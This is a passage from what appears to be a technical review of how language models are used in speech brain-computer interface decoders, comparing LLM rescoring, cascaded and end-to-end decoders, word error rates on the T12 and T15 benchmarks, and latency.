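where $a$ is the phoneme network's score, $g$ the trigram's score and $r$ the rescorer's. The function $z$ puts the scores on each list on a common scale. The weight λ sets how much the phoneme network counts relative to the trigram, and the mixing weight α sets how much the rescorer counts relative to those two together. At α = 0 the rescorer has no effect, and at α = 1 nothing else does. Cinà first kept λ at its published value of 0.3 and tuned only α, then tuned both.

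| Rescorer | α, with λ = 0.3 | WER | α and λ, both tuned | WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 8.09% | – | 8.09% |
| OPT-6.7b | 0.30 | 7.80% | 0.45 and 0.40 | 7.20% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.45 | 7.75% | 0.45 and 0.45 | 7.42% |
| Jev | 0.90 | 7.46% | 0.75 and 2.0 | 6.93% |

With λ at its published setting, adding a seven-billion-parameter LLM lowered the error by only about 0.3 points. Tuning λ as well lowered it by another 0.6 points for OPT, so changing how the scores were combined helped more than adding the LLM. Tuning probably helped because the published λ suited a system whose only language model was the trigram.

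α alone does not show how much a system relies on language, because the trigram sits in the other half of the formula. Jev's settings illustrate this. Its α is high, but so is its λ, which makes the trigram count for much less against the phoneme network. Cinà's reading is that Jev takes over the trigram's job of judging what sounds like English and leaves the first half of the formula to supply the neural evidence.

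Differences this small could be due to chance. To check, Cinà drew 978 sentences at random from the test set thousands of times, allowing repeats, and recalculated the error rates for each draw. Comparing two rescorers on the same draw removes most of the noise caused by some sentences being harder than others. After correction for multiple comparisons, Jev was the only rescorer that clearly beat no rescoring at the published setting (p = 0.018, against 0.070 for each LLM). With both weights tuned, all three rescorers clearly beat no rescoring.

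The evidence that Jev is better than the LLMs is weaker. Jev was ahead in all four comparisons, by 0.28 to 0.49 points, but only its lead over Qwen with both weights tuned reached the usual significance threshold, and that lead was no longer significant after the correction. Cinà claims only that Jev matches the LLMs, in the sense that the data rule out a deficit of more than 0.2 points, and acknowledges setting that margin after the results were in. The test covered only one participant. The neural network's training data also contain 83 of the test sentences as text, but leaving them out of the test did not change the conclusions.

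All of these gains are small compared with the 5.6 points that choosing the best sentence from every list would have removed. OPT removed at most 0.9 of those points, and Jev 1.2. In most cases where the decoder's first choice was wrong, the list contained a better sentence that the rescorer did not rank first.

### Why general LLMs fail when asked to pick

Cinà also gave the two LLMs the same task as Jev. The prompt listed the candidates in the decoder's order, labelled A, B, C, etc., and asked for the label of the most fluent, natural sentence. Qwen picked the true sentence in 29% of the lists and OPT in 27%, whereas always choosing candidate A would have been right in 68%.

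The cause seems to be position bias, a known weakness in which an LLM's answer depends on an option's position in a list rather than its content. OPT used only 13 of the 100 labels. When the models chose something other than A, OPT was right 0.2% of the time and Qwen 2.4%. An LLM that scores one sentence at a time cannot have this bias, because it is not given a list. On an earlier decoder, Cinà tried a standard remedy, giving open models reshuffled lists and combining their answers, but they still did not beat the decoder's first choice.

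Jev chose a label other than A in 28% of the lists and was right in 26.6% of those cases. These figures suggest that, across the 1,397 lists, Jev's picks would have corrected the decoder's first choice about 100 times and replaced a correct first choice about 100 times. For OPT, the same calculation gives about two corrections and 570 correct choices replaced. Used alone, Jev would therefore have produced no more fully correct sentences than the decoder did. It helped only when the formula combined its probabilities with the neural score, which could outweigh a weak preference for the wrong sentence.

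Training for this type of question may make the difference, as Cinà argues, but the evidence is thin. Laya, a small open decision model with 421 million parameters, also failed to improve on the decoder. Jev's provider does not disclose the model's size or design, so Jev's success could come from its training, its scale or both.

### Choosing by language alone

*Decoding the decoder* (Olak, Boccato and Ferrante, 2026) uses T12's recordings to show more directly what happens when a language model chooses a sentence without the neural evidence. The researchers built a network that outputs both phonemes and words. For each recording, they used it to generate 20 candidate sentences by search and another 128 by random sampling from its word probabilities. They then compared several ways of choosing among the candidates.

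| How the sentence was chosen | WER |
|---|---|
| No candidates; most probable word piece at each step | 25.6% |
| Top result of the search | 24.8% |
| LLM score only | 27.2% |
| Fewest differences from the decoded phonemes | 23.2% |
| Probability of the candidate's phonemes, given the brain signal | 22.6% |
| All three scores combined | 19.4% |
| Best possible choice | 14.5% |

Choosing a candidate sentence by its LLM score alone gave worse results than having no candidates to choose from. The candidates came from a word decoder based on BART, a pretrained language model, so most of them probably read like English already. Fluency could not distinguish the right sentence from a fluent wrong one. Closeness to the phonemes was a better guide, and each phoneme measure lowered the error rate by itself.

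The LLM score seemed to help once the phoneme scores limited its influence. The best combination weighted phoneme probability at 9, the match with the decoded phonemes at 4 and the LLM score at 5. The LLM contributed at most 3.2 points to the final result, because the second phoneme score accounts for some of the drop from 22.6% to 19.4%.

Olak and colleagues conclude that heavy language correction can hide whether an improvement comes from reading the brain signal better, and that it could distort the user's meaning when the phrase is unusual. They recommend keeping decoders' output visibly based on the neural evidence.

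### Putting the LLM inside the search

LightBeam, the decoder by Feghhi and colleagues, uses its LLM during the search, when it can still keep weak candidates from being discarded. It runs in about 10 gigabytes of memory instead of 320 and needs less graphics card memory than the baseline program.

The researchers trained each neural network ten times from different starting values and ran its output through both programs. The original network was a gated recurrent unit (GRU), which processes the signal step by step and keeps a running summary. The newer one was a transformer, the type of network used in LLMs, which can directly use information from many earlier moments in the signal.

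| Neural decoder | Search program | T12 | T15, public | T15, private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | Baseline | 9.71% | 6.31% | 6.72% |
| GRU | LightBeam | 9.37% | 5.77% | 6.47% |
| Transformer | LightBeam | 8.08% | 4.44% | 4.59% |

With the same GRU, LightBeam lowered the error rate by 0.25 to 0.54 points, which are small but statistically significant differences. With LightBeam, replacing the GRU with the transformer lowered the error rate by 1.3 to 1.9 points.

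LightBeam's accuracy depended heavily on when the LLM was applied. When Feghhi and colleagues applied it only once, at the end of the sentence, the error rate on validation sentences rose from 14.2% to 17.2% for T12 and from 6.4% to 8.3% for T15, probably because LightBeam's small n-gram model discards too many good candidates on its own. An LLM three times as large lowered T12's error rate by about a third of a percentage point and made no significant difference for T15.

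*Brain-to-Language Decoding* points out that the comparison with the baseline program is imperfect, because LightBeam uses a different n-gram model and a different LLM, and adapts that LLM to text from the benchmarks. Without the adaptation, LightBeam's validation error rose by a relative 12% for T12 and 14% for T15. If its test error rose by as much, it would be about 10.5% for T12 and 6.6% for T15's public set, both worse than the baseline program. LightBeam's lead may therefore depend on adapting the LLM to the kind of sentence being decoded. Feghhi and colleagues acknowledge that a new user might need a calibration period for the same reason. LightBeam's memory saving does not depend on the adaptation.

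Merging also helped when Feghhi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1, with eight billion parameters, to combine the sentences from ten transformers into one. The lowest error rates were 5.01% for T12 and 2.08% and 2.36% for T15's public and private sets. These came from a version of the transformer that needs the whole recording, so it cannot produce text while the person is still speaking.

### How much of the progress comes from the language model

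Answering this requires a single study that changes the neural decoder and the language model separately, as *Time-Masked Transformers* does on T12's hidden test sentences. The paper's main idea is a training method that blanks out several stretches of brain activity in each training recording, just over half of the total on average, so that the network cannot memorise its few thousand examples. The paper tests the original GRU and a transformer trained in this way, each with the live trigram set-up and with the offline set-up of a 5-gram model and OPT.

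| | Trigram | 5-gram and OPT | Gain from the language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GRU | 15.25% | 11.12% | 4.13 points |
| Time-masked transformer | 12.27% | 8.54% | 3.73 points |
| Gain from the neural decoder | 2.98 points | 2.58 points | |

The stronger language models contributed somewhat more than the better neural decoder. The two gains hardly overlapped, and each was slightly larger in relative terms when the other was present. Most of the neural gain came from masking rather than the transformer. With masking and some minor changes, a GRU reached 12.46%, not significantly worse than the transformer's 12.27%.

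The language gain of about 4 points makes up more than half of the progress, but an LLM explains only part of it, because it includes the move from three-word to five-word counts. In Cinà's test, where the LLM was the only addition, the gain was 0.3 to 0.9 points, although the test used a different participant whose error rate was already lower. The largest gains with an LLM, 2 points or more, came from merging and also required ten neural decoders and fine-tuning on the benchmark's own sentences.

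The amount of neural data had a larger effect than any of these changes to the language model. With the trigram set-up, using only one of T12's two electrode arrays in the speech motor area raised the transformer's error rate by 5.6 points. Training on 5 days of recordings instead of 24 raised it by 10.9 points.

Some of the gain from language models may also be specific to the benchmarks. *Time-Masked Transformers* warns that LLMs may have been trained on Switchboard, the source of T12's sentences. An LLM trained on the test sentences would seem more useful in these tests than it would be for someone saying something new. None of the replays here measures this effect. Cinà excluded repeated sentences, but this addresses overlap with the neural decoder's training data, not the LLM's.

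Language models can also improve the neural decoder, which makes their contributions harder to separate. Brain signals drift from day to day, so a decoder trained on earlier days becomes less accurate. *Time-Masked Transformers* adjusts the decoder slightly after each attempt, treating the language model's corrected sentence as the right answer. Over five later recording days, the error rate stayed between 22.9% and 24.0%, whereas without the adjustment it rose from 23.9% to 32.3%. However, when the language model overrides the user, the decoder may learn from the wrong words.

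Good results are also possible without an LLM. *Do Speech BCIs Need Larger Models?* combines a new neural decoder with a small speech-recognition model and a 5-gram model, and reports error rates of 6.19% for T12 and 1.62% for T15. The T15 error rate is lower than that of any merged LLM system. Without the 5-gram model, the error rates were 12.61% and 5.17%. Even with this stronger neural decoder, the 5-gram model's simple word counts removed about half of the remaining errors for T12 and about two thirds for T15.

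## Decoders in which a language or speech model writes the text directly

The decoder in *Do Speech BCIs Need Larger Models?* passes its neural network's output straight to Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, which writes the text one word piece at a time. It uses no dictionary search. Other teams have built decoders of this kind around LLMs.

One reason to use these decoders is that brain recordings are scarce. The two benchmarks have 8,000 to 9,000 training sentences each, while Whisper was trained on 680,000 hours of speech. *Teaching Wav2Vec2 the Language of the Brain* (2025) aimed to adapt another pretrained speech model to neural data for this reason. The other reason is that all the stages can be trained together. In a cascaded decoder, the network is trained to predict phonemes accurately, which does not always produce better sentences. In an end-to-end decoder, training can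 adjust every part of the system to reduce errors in the final sentence.

### How brain activity enters a pretrained model

An LLM converts each token into a vector, a list of typically a thousand or more numbers, and does all its further calculations on those vectors. Another network can therefore give the LLM input other than text by converting that input into vectors the LLM can use. LLMs that accept images work this way.

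Zhang, He and colleagues applied the method to speech BCIs in *A cross-species neural foundation model for end-to-end speech decoding*. Their system, BIT ("brain-to-text"), uses a transformer encoder to divide the recording into 100-millisecond patches and turn each into a vector that also reflects the rest of the sentence. A small network called a projector converts these vectors to the format of the LLM's token vectors. The LLM receives the converted vectors, followed by a written instruction to decode them into an English sentence, and generates the sentence token by token.

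The team trained BIT in three stages. First, the encoder learned to fill in masked patches of brain activity. This requires no knowledge of what the person was saying, so the team could use 367 hours of recordings, about 98 from people and 269 from monkeys doing movement tasks. Next, the encoder learned to recognise phonemes with CTC. Finally, the team trained the encoder, the projector and a small set of weights added to the LLM so that the system produced the right sentence.

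The last stage penalises two things. One is giving the correct next token a low probability, the usual penalty for a language model. The other, the contrastive loss, is high when a recording's vectors do not match those of its sentence. For each sentence $i$ in a training batch, BIT averages the neural vectors and the text vectors separately and maps both averages into a shared space, giving $s_i$ and $t_i$. The penalty is

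$$-\log \frac{\exp(s_i \cdot t_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{B} \exp(s_i \cdot t_j/\tau)}$$

where $B$ is the number of sentences in the batch and τ is a scaling factor learned in training. The product $s_i \cdot t_j$ is largest when the two vectors point the same way. The fraction can be read as the probability of picking the right text for the recording from all the texts in the batch. A second term does the reverse, picking the right recording for each text.

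With T15's data, a batch held only eight sentences, so the model had to tell each recording's correct text from just seven wrong ones. Zhang, He and colleagues found that the contrastive loss still lowered the word error rate, and they expect larger batches to help more. Averaging discards most of the information about word order, so the model has to learn word order from the next-token penalty.

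### No language weight to turn down

An end-to-end decoder calculates the probability of a sentence as

$$P(W \mid X) = \prod_{t} P(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}, X)$$

Each factor depends on both the earlier words and the brain activity. In the invented example "I thought she was wry", an engineer could lower a cascaded decoder's β until "wry" scored higher than "right". An end-to-end decoder might give "right" a probability of 98%, and its output would not show that the brain signal better matched "wry". Training sets the balance between the two kinds of evidence across millions of weights.

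An engineer might be able to recover a rough equivalent of β by running the model with the brain activity blanked out, which gives an estimate of the built-in prior, and subtracting part of that estimate from each candidate's score. BIT does not do this. *Do Speech BCIs Need Larger Models?* adds a separate n-gram model with an adjustable weight, but setting that weight to zero removes only the n-gram model's influence and leaves Whisper's built-in prior over English in place.

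### What BIT gained

Sheng Feng and colleagues built the earlier end-to-end decoder in 2024 from a recurrent network and a text LLM. It had a word error rate of 24.69% on T12's hidden test sentences. Zhang, He and colleagues tested their encoder both with an LLM writing the text and in a cascade with a 5-gram model and OPT.

| T12, hidden test sentences | One model | Ten models merged |
|---|---|---|
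| Earlier end-to-end decoder | 24.69% | – |
| BIT, end-to-end | 15.67% | 10.22% |
| BIT encoder in a cascade | 6.35% | 5.10% |

The paper's abstract reports a drop in error rate from 24.69% to 10.22%. The 10.22% figure depends on a separately trained stage, in which a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 merges the output of ten models, so 15.67% is the better measure of what a single end-to-end network can do. The benchmark's baseline cascade, which used an older neural decoder, had an error rate of 9.76%.

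The fall from 24.69% to 15.67% also combines the effects of several changes, because BIT has a different encoder, pretrains it, and uses a different type of LLM. Human recordings contributed more to the pretraining gain than monkey recordings. The pretraining data included brain activity from the hidden test sentences, though not their text. A real user's future recordings would not be available for pretraining. When the team left all human speech recordings out of pretraining, the cascade's error rate rose from 6.35% to 7.24%, while the end-to-end error rate stayed about the same, at 15.34%.

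### Audio LLMs and speech-recognition models

BIT's best results came from Aero1-Audio, an audio LLM (a text LLM extended to accept sound) with 1.5 billion parameters. It is built on Qwen2.5-1.5B, so it starts with what that model learned from text. A speech-recognition model such as Whisper learns from recordings paired with transcripts. It also predicts each token partly from the tokens before it, so it has a language prior too, but one learned from much less text.

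Zhang, He and colleagues found that audio LLMs made fewer errors than text LLMs of similar size. They attribute this to BIT's encoder, which learned phonemes and so produces vectors that carry information about sounds, which a model trained on audio can already use. Smaller LLMs also generally did better than larger ones. They argue that turning brain activity into English does not require the advanced reasoning of larger models, and that there are too few labelled sentences to adapt a large model well.

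*Do Speech BCIs Need Larger Models?* tests more models on T15's validation sentences. The table shows each model's best result across three amounts of fine-tuning.

| Model that writes the text | Type | Parameters | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-tiny | Speech recognition | 34 million | 28.5% |
| Whisper-base | Speech recognition | 74 million | 21.8% |
| Whisper-small | Speech recognition | 244 million | 6.8% |
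| Whisper-medium | Speech recognition | 769 million | 13.1% |
| Whisper-large | Speech recognition | 1.55 billion | 14.6% |
| Aero1-Audio | Audio LLM | 1.5 billion | 8.3% |
| Qwen2 | Text LLM | 1.5 billion | 10.5% |
| Llama 3.1 | Text LLM | 8 billion | 11.0% |

The paper concludes that audio-trained models consistently beat text LLMs of similar or larger size. Aero1-Audio fits that pattern, but Whisper-large does worse than Qwen2, a text model of about the same size. Whisper-small also beats the next smaller and larger Whisper models by a suspiciously large margin. The final system uses Whisper-small, so the researchers may have tuned the other components to suit it.

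Pretraining on text may improve accuracy only slightly. Olak and colleagues trained their decoder for T12 with a pretrained BART writing the words, then with an identical network initialized with random weights. The word error rate was 25.2% or 25.6% with pretraining, depending on how much of BART they fine-tuned, and 25.8% without it. Nearly all the useful knowledge of English in this decoder therefore came from the benchmark's training sentences. BART is a fairly small text model, so the result may not hold for an audio LLM or for Whisper. BIT's comparisons do not include an LLM with random weights.

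### One network with two outputs

*BrainWhisperer* (Boccato, Olak and Ferrante, 2026) adapts Whisper so that the same network can work either way. Convolutional layers turn the brain activity into vectors, which enter Whisper's encoder where processed sound normally would. The encoder's early layers can use only a short stretch of the signal around each moment, because the movements that produce a speech sound depend mostly on what happens just before and after it. This restriction follows earlier findings that Whisper's first layers represent phonemes and its later layers represent words.

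An extra output partway through the encoder gives phoneme probabilities, which a conventional search can turn into text using a 5-gram model and rescoring. The rest of the encoder feeds Whisper's text decoder, which writes the sentence directly. Training uses the sum of a phoneme loss and a next-token loss, with a separate run of the network for each. Masking parts of the recording prevented overfitting on phonemes but made next-token training unstable, so the researchers used it only for phoneme training.

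A network trained on recordings from T15, T12 and a study of inner speech had a word error rate on T15's hidden test sentences of 5.2% by the phoneme route and 8.7% by the direct route. When trained on T15's recordings alone, its error rates were 5.9% and 10.2%.

The extra recordings did not clearly improve the reading of the brain signal. On a second set of T15's sentences, they raised the phoneme error rate from 8.6% to 9.5% and left the phoneme route's word error rate at 5.4%. The direct route's word error rate, however, fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. It may have improved because Whisper's text decoder learned more from the added sentences about the kind of English in the benchmark. Zhang, He and colleagues had found that training on labelled data from several people made BIT worse.

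*FETTUCCINE* (Pandarinath, 2026) also adapts speech-recognition models and reports a word error rate as low as 4.39% on public recordings from one implant user, better than previous end-to-end methods. The models can run on a mobile device, and further fine-tuning kept them usable on later recording days.

### Why cascades still make fewer errors

The T15 results allow a direct comparison because several teams tested the same encoder with and without a separate language model. The figures for the recurrent network and BIT are taken from Boccato and colleagues, who list them alongside their own.

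| Neural encoder, T15 hidden test sentences | With a 5-gram model | Text written directly |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline recurrent network | 6.7% | 16.0% |
| BIT, no pretraining | 5.2% | 12.2% |
| BIT, pretrained | 4.1% | 11.1% |
| BrainWhisperer, T15 only | 5.9% | 10.2% |
| BrainWhisperer, several datasets | 5.2% | 8.7% |
| *Do Speech BCIs Need Larger Models?* | 1.6% | 5.2% |

In the last row, the 5-gram model re-ranks sentences that Whisper has already written, so the system is not a conventional cascade. In every row, the version with the 5-gram model makes fewer errors. The gap is smaller for BrainWhisperer than for the unpretrained BIT, mainly because BrainWhisperer's direct route makes fewer errors. When trained on T15's recordings alone, its phoneme route is also slightly worse, at 5.9% against 5.2%.

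A shortage of labelled brain recordings probably explains much of the gap. The encoder in a cascade has to learn only 41 labels, and a pronouncing dictionary supplies the spelling of every word. An end-to-end decoder has to use the same few thousand sentences to learn how brain activity relates to a language model's internal vectors. Zhang, He and colleagues think LLMs would need far more labelled data to overtake cascades.

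The search method also affects accuracy. A cascade compares many candidate sentences, whereas BIT writes one, choosing each token at random from the most probable. An early mistake then affects the rest of the sentence, and the same recording can produce different sentences on different runs. The team chose random sampling because a wide beam search was too slow, and acknowledges that a better method could reduce errors. Merging ten models lowered BIT's end-to-end error on T12 by 35%, compared with 20% for the cascade, perhaps partly because merging evens out these random choices.

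Finally, the cascade can draw on more knowledge of English. BIT's 5-gram model was built from 634 million sentences, and OPT adds 6.7 billion parameters. But some of this advantage may be specific to the benchmark. In *Do Speech BCIs Need Larger Models?*, the main 5-gram model lowered the validation error from 6.8% to 2.6%, while one described as mismatched lowered it only to 6.2%. Judging by its file name, the 4-gram model in the same study was built partly from text from Switchboard, which is also the source of most of the test sentences. The n-gram model might help much less for someone who talks about other things.

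Training all the stages together has not yet closed the gap, although it was one of the main reasons for building end-to-end decoders. In the same study, training everything at once gave validation error rates of 34.2% for T12 and 20.7% for T15, compared with 15.0% and 6.8% when the encoder was trained first and the text-writing stage afterwards. The encoder stayed fixed during that second stage, so errors in the final sentence were not used to adjust it. BIT does adjust its encoder in the last stage, but it also needs the earlier phoneme training to reach a low error rate.

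### Writing letters without a language model

Khanday, Gonzalez-Lopez and colleagues (2026) removed the language model in *End-to-End Intracortical Speech Decoding from Neural Activity*. Their network of about 47 million parameters uses CTC to turn T15's brain activity into letters and spaces, taking the most probable character at each step. It has no dictionary, so it can produce any spelling, including words that do not exist. For example, it decoded "I like to enjoy my life in the country" as "I like to enjoe my live in the cuntrry".

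The decoder's character error rate was 23.8% on the validation sentences, compared with 30.0% for a recurrent network. The researchers did not report a word error rate. Over the 20 months of recordings, error rates were around 10% in early sessions and 40–45% in later ones. The researchers distorted the training recordings, for example by adding noise or blanking out short stretches. Without this step, the error rate was 39.6%.

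Khanday and colleagues conclude that most errors come from misplaced word boundaries, because the ten most frequent character confusions all involve a space. This is doubtful because the space is the most common character in English text and the letters it was confused with are also very common, so poor alignment between the decoded and correct sentences could produce the same pattern. Their examples of partly correct sentences also have misspelled words but correctly placed spaces.

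The encoder in *Do Speech BCIs Need Larger Models?* has a character error rate of 9.0% on T15's validation sentences, so the 23.8% is not the best result the signal allows.

### Evidence that the brain signal determines the text

A model that can write fluent English unaided could, in principle, ignore much of the brain activity. The low error rates show that these models don't ignore it entirely, since a language model could not guess most of the words in hundreds of unrelated sentences. Stronger evidence comes from changing the encoder while keeping the same text-writing model. In *Do Speech BCIs Need Larger Models?*, replacing a GRU with the study's own encoder lowered the error rate from 10.5% to 6.8% with Whisper-small, and from 14.6% to 9.9% with an audio LLM. These gains came from better reading of the brain signal.

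The mistakes also suggest that these decoders use the brain signal. Zhang, He and colleagues found that BIT's wrong words tended to resemble the intended ones in spelling or sound. BrainWhisperer's direct route turned the random words "turquoise teams dollars" into text beginning "cocquoise teans", which are not English words and must reflect the sounds it detected. But it produced only three words for a six-word sentence. Pandarinath used saliency maps, which estimate how strongly each part of the input affects the output, and found that the most influential neural features were consistent with the known physiology of speech.

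None of this shows how often the built-in prior overrides a word that the signal favoured. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* stresses that models that learn to complete sentences need tests on unfamiliar text and comparisons with matched inputs. One such test would give the decoder noise, or the recording of a different sentence, and measure how accurate it remained. Neither BIT nor BrainWhisperer reports this test, and neither gives a separate error rate for T15's random-word sentences, where a language prior is least useful. Researchers have run noise controls mainly on recordings from outside the skull, where the signal is much weaker.

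## Measurements of delay and speed

"Speed" can mean three things in a speech BCI, and a language model affects each of them differently. The live delay is the time between an attempted sound and its effect on the words on the screen. The finalisation delay is the time between the end of an attempted sentence and the display of its final text. Words per minute measures how quickly the user communicates. Decoders that write text directly usually finish sooner than cascades, but they make more errors.

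A system can decode many words per minute and still have a long delay. *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026), a review, lists a 2023 system that decoded silently attempted sentences at a median of 78.3 words per minute. Its user, a woman known as Ann, has electrodes on the surface of her brain. Ellery, writing for the University of California, reports that the system had a delay of about eight seconds for a single sentence.

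### Words shown during speech

Card and colleagues estimate that T15's system has a delay of 160 to 240 milliseconds in live use. To reduce noise, the system averages each 20-millisecond bin with its neighbours, and waiting for the later bins takes 160 milliseconds. The neural decoder then takes in the signal in 80-millisecond steps, which adds between 0 and 80 milliseconds. Running the neural decoder and the language model usually takes less than 1 millisecond each.

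The language model has almost no effect on how soon words start to appear, because the system uses only word counts while T15 is speaking and runs the LLM only after he stops.

The language model affects how soon the right words appear. The system needs 160 to 240 milliseconds to process a moment of brain activity, but the search can change a word later. In the invented example "their ice cream melted", the screen might show "there I scream" until the last word makes "ice cream" more likely. A better language model could make the right words appear earlier, even if it took slightly longer to run.

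Some of the most accurate methods cannot display words live. An LLM that merges the output of several decoders needs complete sentences from them, and a network that reads the recording forwards and backwards needs the whole recording. *Time-Masked Transformers with Lightweight Test-Time Adaptation for Neural Speech Decoding* argues that a decoder for clinical use should work on short stretches of signal rather than wait for the whole utterance.

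### The wait for the final text

When T15 stops trying to speak, his system smooths the signal again over the whole sentence, repeats the decoding and search, and then re-ranks the candidates with an LLM. Card and colleagues timed these steps with the recurrent network T15 used at first and with the transformer that replaced it 600 days after his operation.

| Median time in milliseconds | Recurrent network | Transformer |
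|---|---|---|
| Phoneme decoding | 772 | 85 |
| Language stage (n-gram search and LLM) | 1,921 | 1,623 |
| Whole finalisation, all sentences | 2,657 | 1,791 |
| Whole finalisation, under 20 words | 2,072 | 1,171 |
| Whole finalisation, 20 words or more | 6,258 | 5,181 |

The median delays for the two stages do not add up to the median total delay, because a sentence with a typical phoneme time may have an unusually long language time. Each stage's share is therefore approximate, but the language stage clearly causes most of the delay, roughly 70% with the recurrent network and 90% with the transformer.

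Most of the transformer's time saving came from phoneme decoding. The language stage also became about 300 milliseconds shorter, possibly because clearer phoneme probabilities meant the search had fewer plausible sentences to consider. Differences between the sentences in the two sets of timings could also explain this reduction.

The n-gram search, rather than the LLM, may take up most of the time in the language stage. Cinà timed the re-ranking step alone, using T15's saved candidate lists. OPT, the LLM with 6.7 billion parameters, took a median of 27 milliseconds per list on an L40S, a graphics processor (GPU) made for data centres. One list in twenty took more than 134 milliseconds. If the computer in T15's home re-ranks candidates at a similar speed, the LLM accounts for only a small part of the 1.6 seconds, though a slower GPU would increase its share.

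The wait for the final text is short compared with the time spent saying the sentence. T15's sentences at home averaged 10.7 words, which take about 11.5 seconds at his average of 56 words per minute. A 1.2-second wait adds about 10%. A 30-word utterance takes 32 seconds, and a 5.2-second wait adds about 16%.

The wait matters more to a listener than to someone reading the screen, who can follow the live words. T15's synthetic voice speaks only after the text is final. For an average sentence, the voice starts nearly 13 seconds after T15 begins speaking, and T15 is still speaking for most of that time. Even if the language model took no time, the listener would wait more than 11 seconds.

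### Ways to shorten the wait

Several teams have measured faster ways of producing the final text. Their timings include different steps and come from different hardware, so the table lists the steps and hardware for each timing.

| Method | Hardware | What the time includes | Time per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| T15's home system with the transformer | Four networked computers | All processing after speech ends | 1,791 ms (median) |
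| OPT re-ranking saved candidates | One L40S GPU | Re-ranking only | 27 ms (median) |
| Jev re-ranking the same candidates | The provider's servers | Re-ranking and the internet connection | 282 ms (median) |
| Graph search and language-model rescoring | One A100 GPU and a CPU | Decoding a complete recording | 639 ms (average) |
| BART decoder with rescoring | One H100 GPU | Decoding a complete recording | 320 ms (average) |
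| BART decoder, direct text | One H100 GPU | Decoding a complete recording | 52 ms (average) |
| BrainWhisperer, phoneme route | About 300 GB of memory | N-gram rescoring | About 750 ms |
| BrainWhisperer, direct text | 2 GB of GPU memory | Writing the text | About 50 ms |

Cinà found that re-ranking with Jev, the commercial decision model, over the internet took about ten times as long as with OPT on a local GPU. Most of that time was due to the internet connection. In a test from London, a request took a median of 262 milliseconds, of which the provider's servers accounted for 62. Cutting the list to two candidates saved only 9 milliseconds. Cinà estimates that Jev would take 60 to 100 milliseconds if it ran close to the user, but could not test this because the model is available only as a hosted service.

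The hosted model is cheaper for a single user. Jev costs about 7 US cents per thousand sentences, while renting an L40S GPU around the clock costs $43.68 a day. The rented GPU becomes cheaper per sentence only above about 640,000 sentences a day, far more than one person could say. But a hosted model sends the user's decoded speech to another company and stops working when the connection fails.

Leaving out the search saves much more time. Olak and colleagues' decoder, which uses BART to generate the words, took 52 milliseconds per sentence on T12's recordings. Generating 148 candidates and re-ranking them added 268 milliseconds on the same GPU and lowered the word error rate from 25.6% to 19.4%. A pipeline with the older kind of graph search took 639 milliseconds, but it ran on an older GPU, which may explain some of the extra time.

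These figures are averages over 880 complete recordings, with a mean of six words per sentence. The researchers divided the total running time by the number of sentences, which measures throughput, not how long a person using the system live would wait. A live user may also say much longer sentences.

Boccato and colleagues report a similar gap for BrainWhisperer, although they do not name the GPU. The direct route takes about 50 milliseconds. The phoneme route needs about 750 milliseconds for n-gram rescoring and about 300 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary personal computer has.

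The faster route also makes more mistakes, and correcting them takes time. BrainWhisperer's direct route got 3.5 more words wrong per hundred than its phoneme route, or about 0.37 extra errors in a sentence of 10.7 words. The direct route saves about 0.7 seconds per sentence, so it saves time overall only if the user can correct a wrong word in less than about 1.9 seconds. T15 makes corrections by looking at buttons on the screen or by moving a cursor. Selecting a button by gaze takes 0.5 to 1 second, and one correction probably needs several selections. A user who corrects every mistake would probably finish sooner with the phoneme route, though someone who lets small mistakes stand might prefer the direct route.

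T15's system fills a wheeled rack, with separate computers for recording, processing the signal, running the neural decoder and running the language models. He can use it around his home but not outside it. Smaller models would make a portable system easier to build. The decoder in *Do Speech BCIs Need Larger Models?* has 3.7% of the parameters of existing approaches.

Pandarinath describes FETTUCCINE, the first brain-to-text decoder to run on a mobile device. It processes recordings at up to 370 times real time. At that speed, ten seconds of brain activity would take about 27 milliseconds to process. The speed is the maximum for a family of models, and the most accurate model may not be the fastest. Like the times for BrainWhisperer, it measures computing speed on existing recordings, not the delay in a conversation.

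Pandarinath also argues that current language models disrupt conversation because their delays vary so much. On T15's home system, long sentences took more than four times as long to finalise as short ones, which supports this argument. A listener can get used to a constant pause but may mistake an unpredictable one for the end of the speaker's turn.

Engineers can also have the system do some of the work while the user is still speaking. With delayed fusion, the LLM scores partial sentences at intervals, so less work is left at the end. This works only if each round of scoring finishes before the next is due. It takes more computing in total, but the user waits for only the last part of it.

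### Voice without waiting for the sentence

A streaming voice synthesiser removes most of the delay by turning brain activity into sound while the person is still trying to speak. Kaylo Littlejohn, Cheol Jun Cho and colleagues built one for Ann and published it in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025. According to Ellery, the first sound came within one second of the brain signal marking the start of an attempt to speak.

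This is much faster than the earlier eight seconds, but the two numbers are not quite comparable because one second is the time to the first sound, while eight seconds is the delay for a whole sentence. Ann can now keep speaking while the voice follows her, without stopping after each sentence for the system to catch up.

Training such a system requires recordings of brain activity paired with the sound the system should produce. Ann makes no sound when she tries to speak, so the researchers had her silently try to say sentences shown on a screen, and used a text-to-speech program to create the missing audio. They used recordings from before her injury to make the output resemble her own voice. The network then learned to convert short windows of brain activity into the matching stretches of sound.

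Maitreyee Wairagkar and colleagues built a voice synthesiser for T15 that uses signals from his implanted electrodes (*An instantaneous voice-synthesis neuroprosthesis*, 2025). The network in *Brain2Speech-Net* (2026) also produces speech without first choosing words. It aligns the brain recording with phoneme representations inside a pretrained text-to-speech model, which then generates the sound. The paper argues that cascades are slower and that mistakes in one stage carry over into the next.

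A system that streams speech cannot correct a sentence before the listener hears it. A text decoder can use the later word "melted" to change "I screen" to "ice cream". A streaming system has already spoken "I screen" by the time it receives the signal for "melted", so the listener, rather than the language model, has to guess the intended words from the context.

Speech output doesn't need every correction that text does. A text decoder needs a language model to distinguish "their" from "there", but a voice synthesiser doesn't, because the two words sound the same. The remaining errors are confusions between sounds, such as M and N. The speech system also has fewer opportunities to replace an unusual sentence with a common one, because no later stage re-ranks whole sentences. It can still learn from its training data which sounds usually follow each other.

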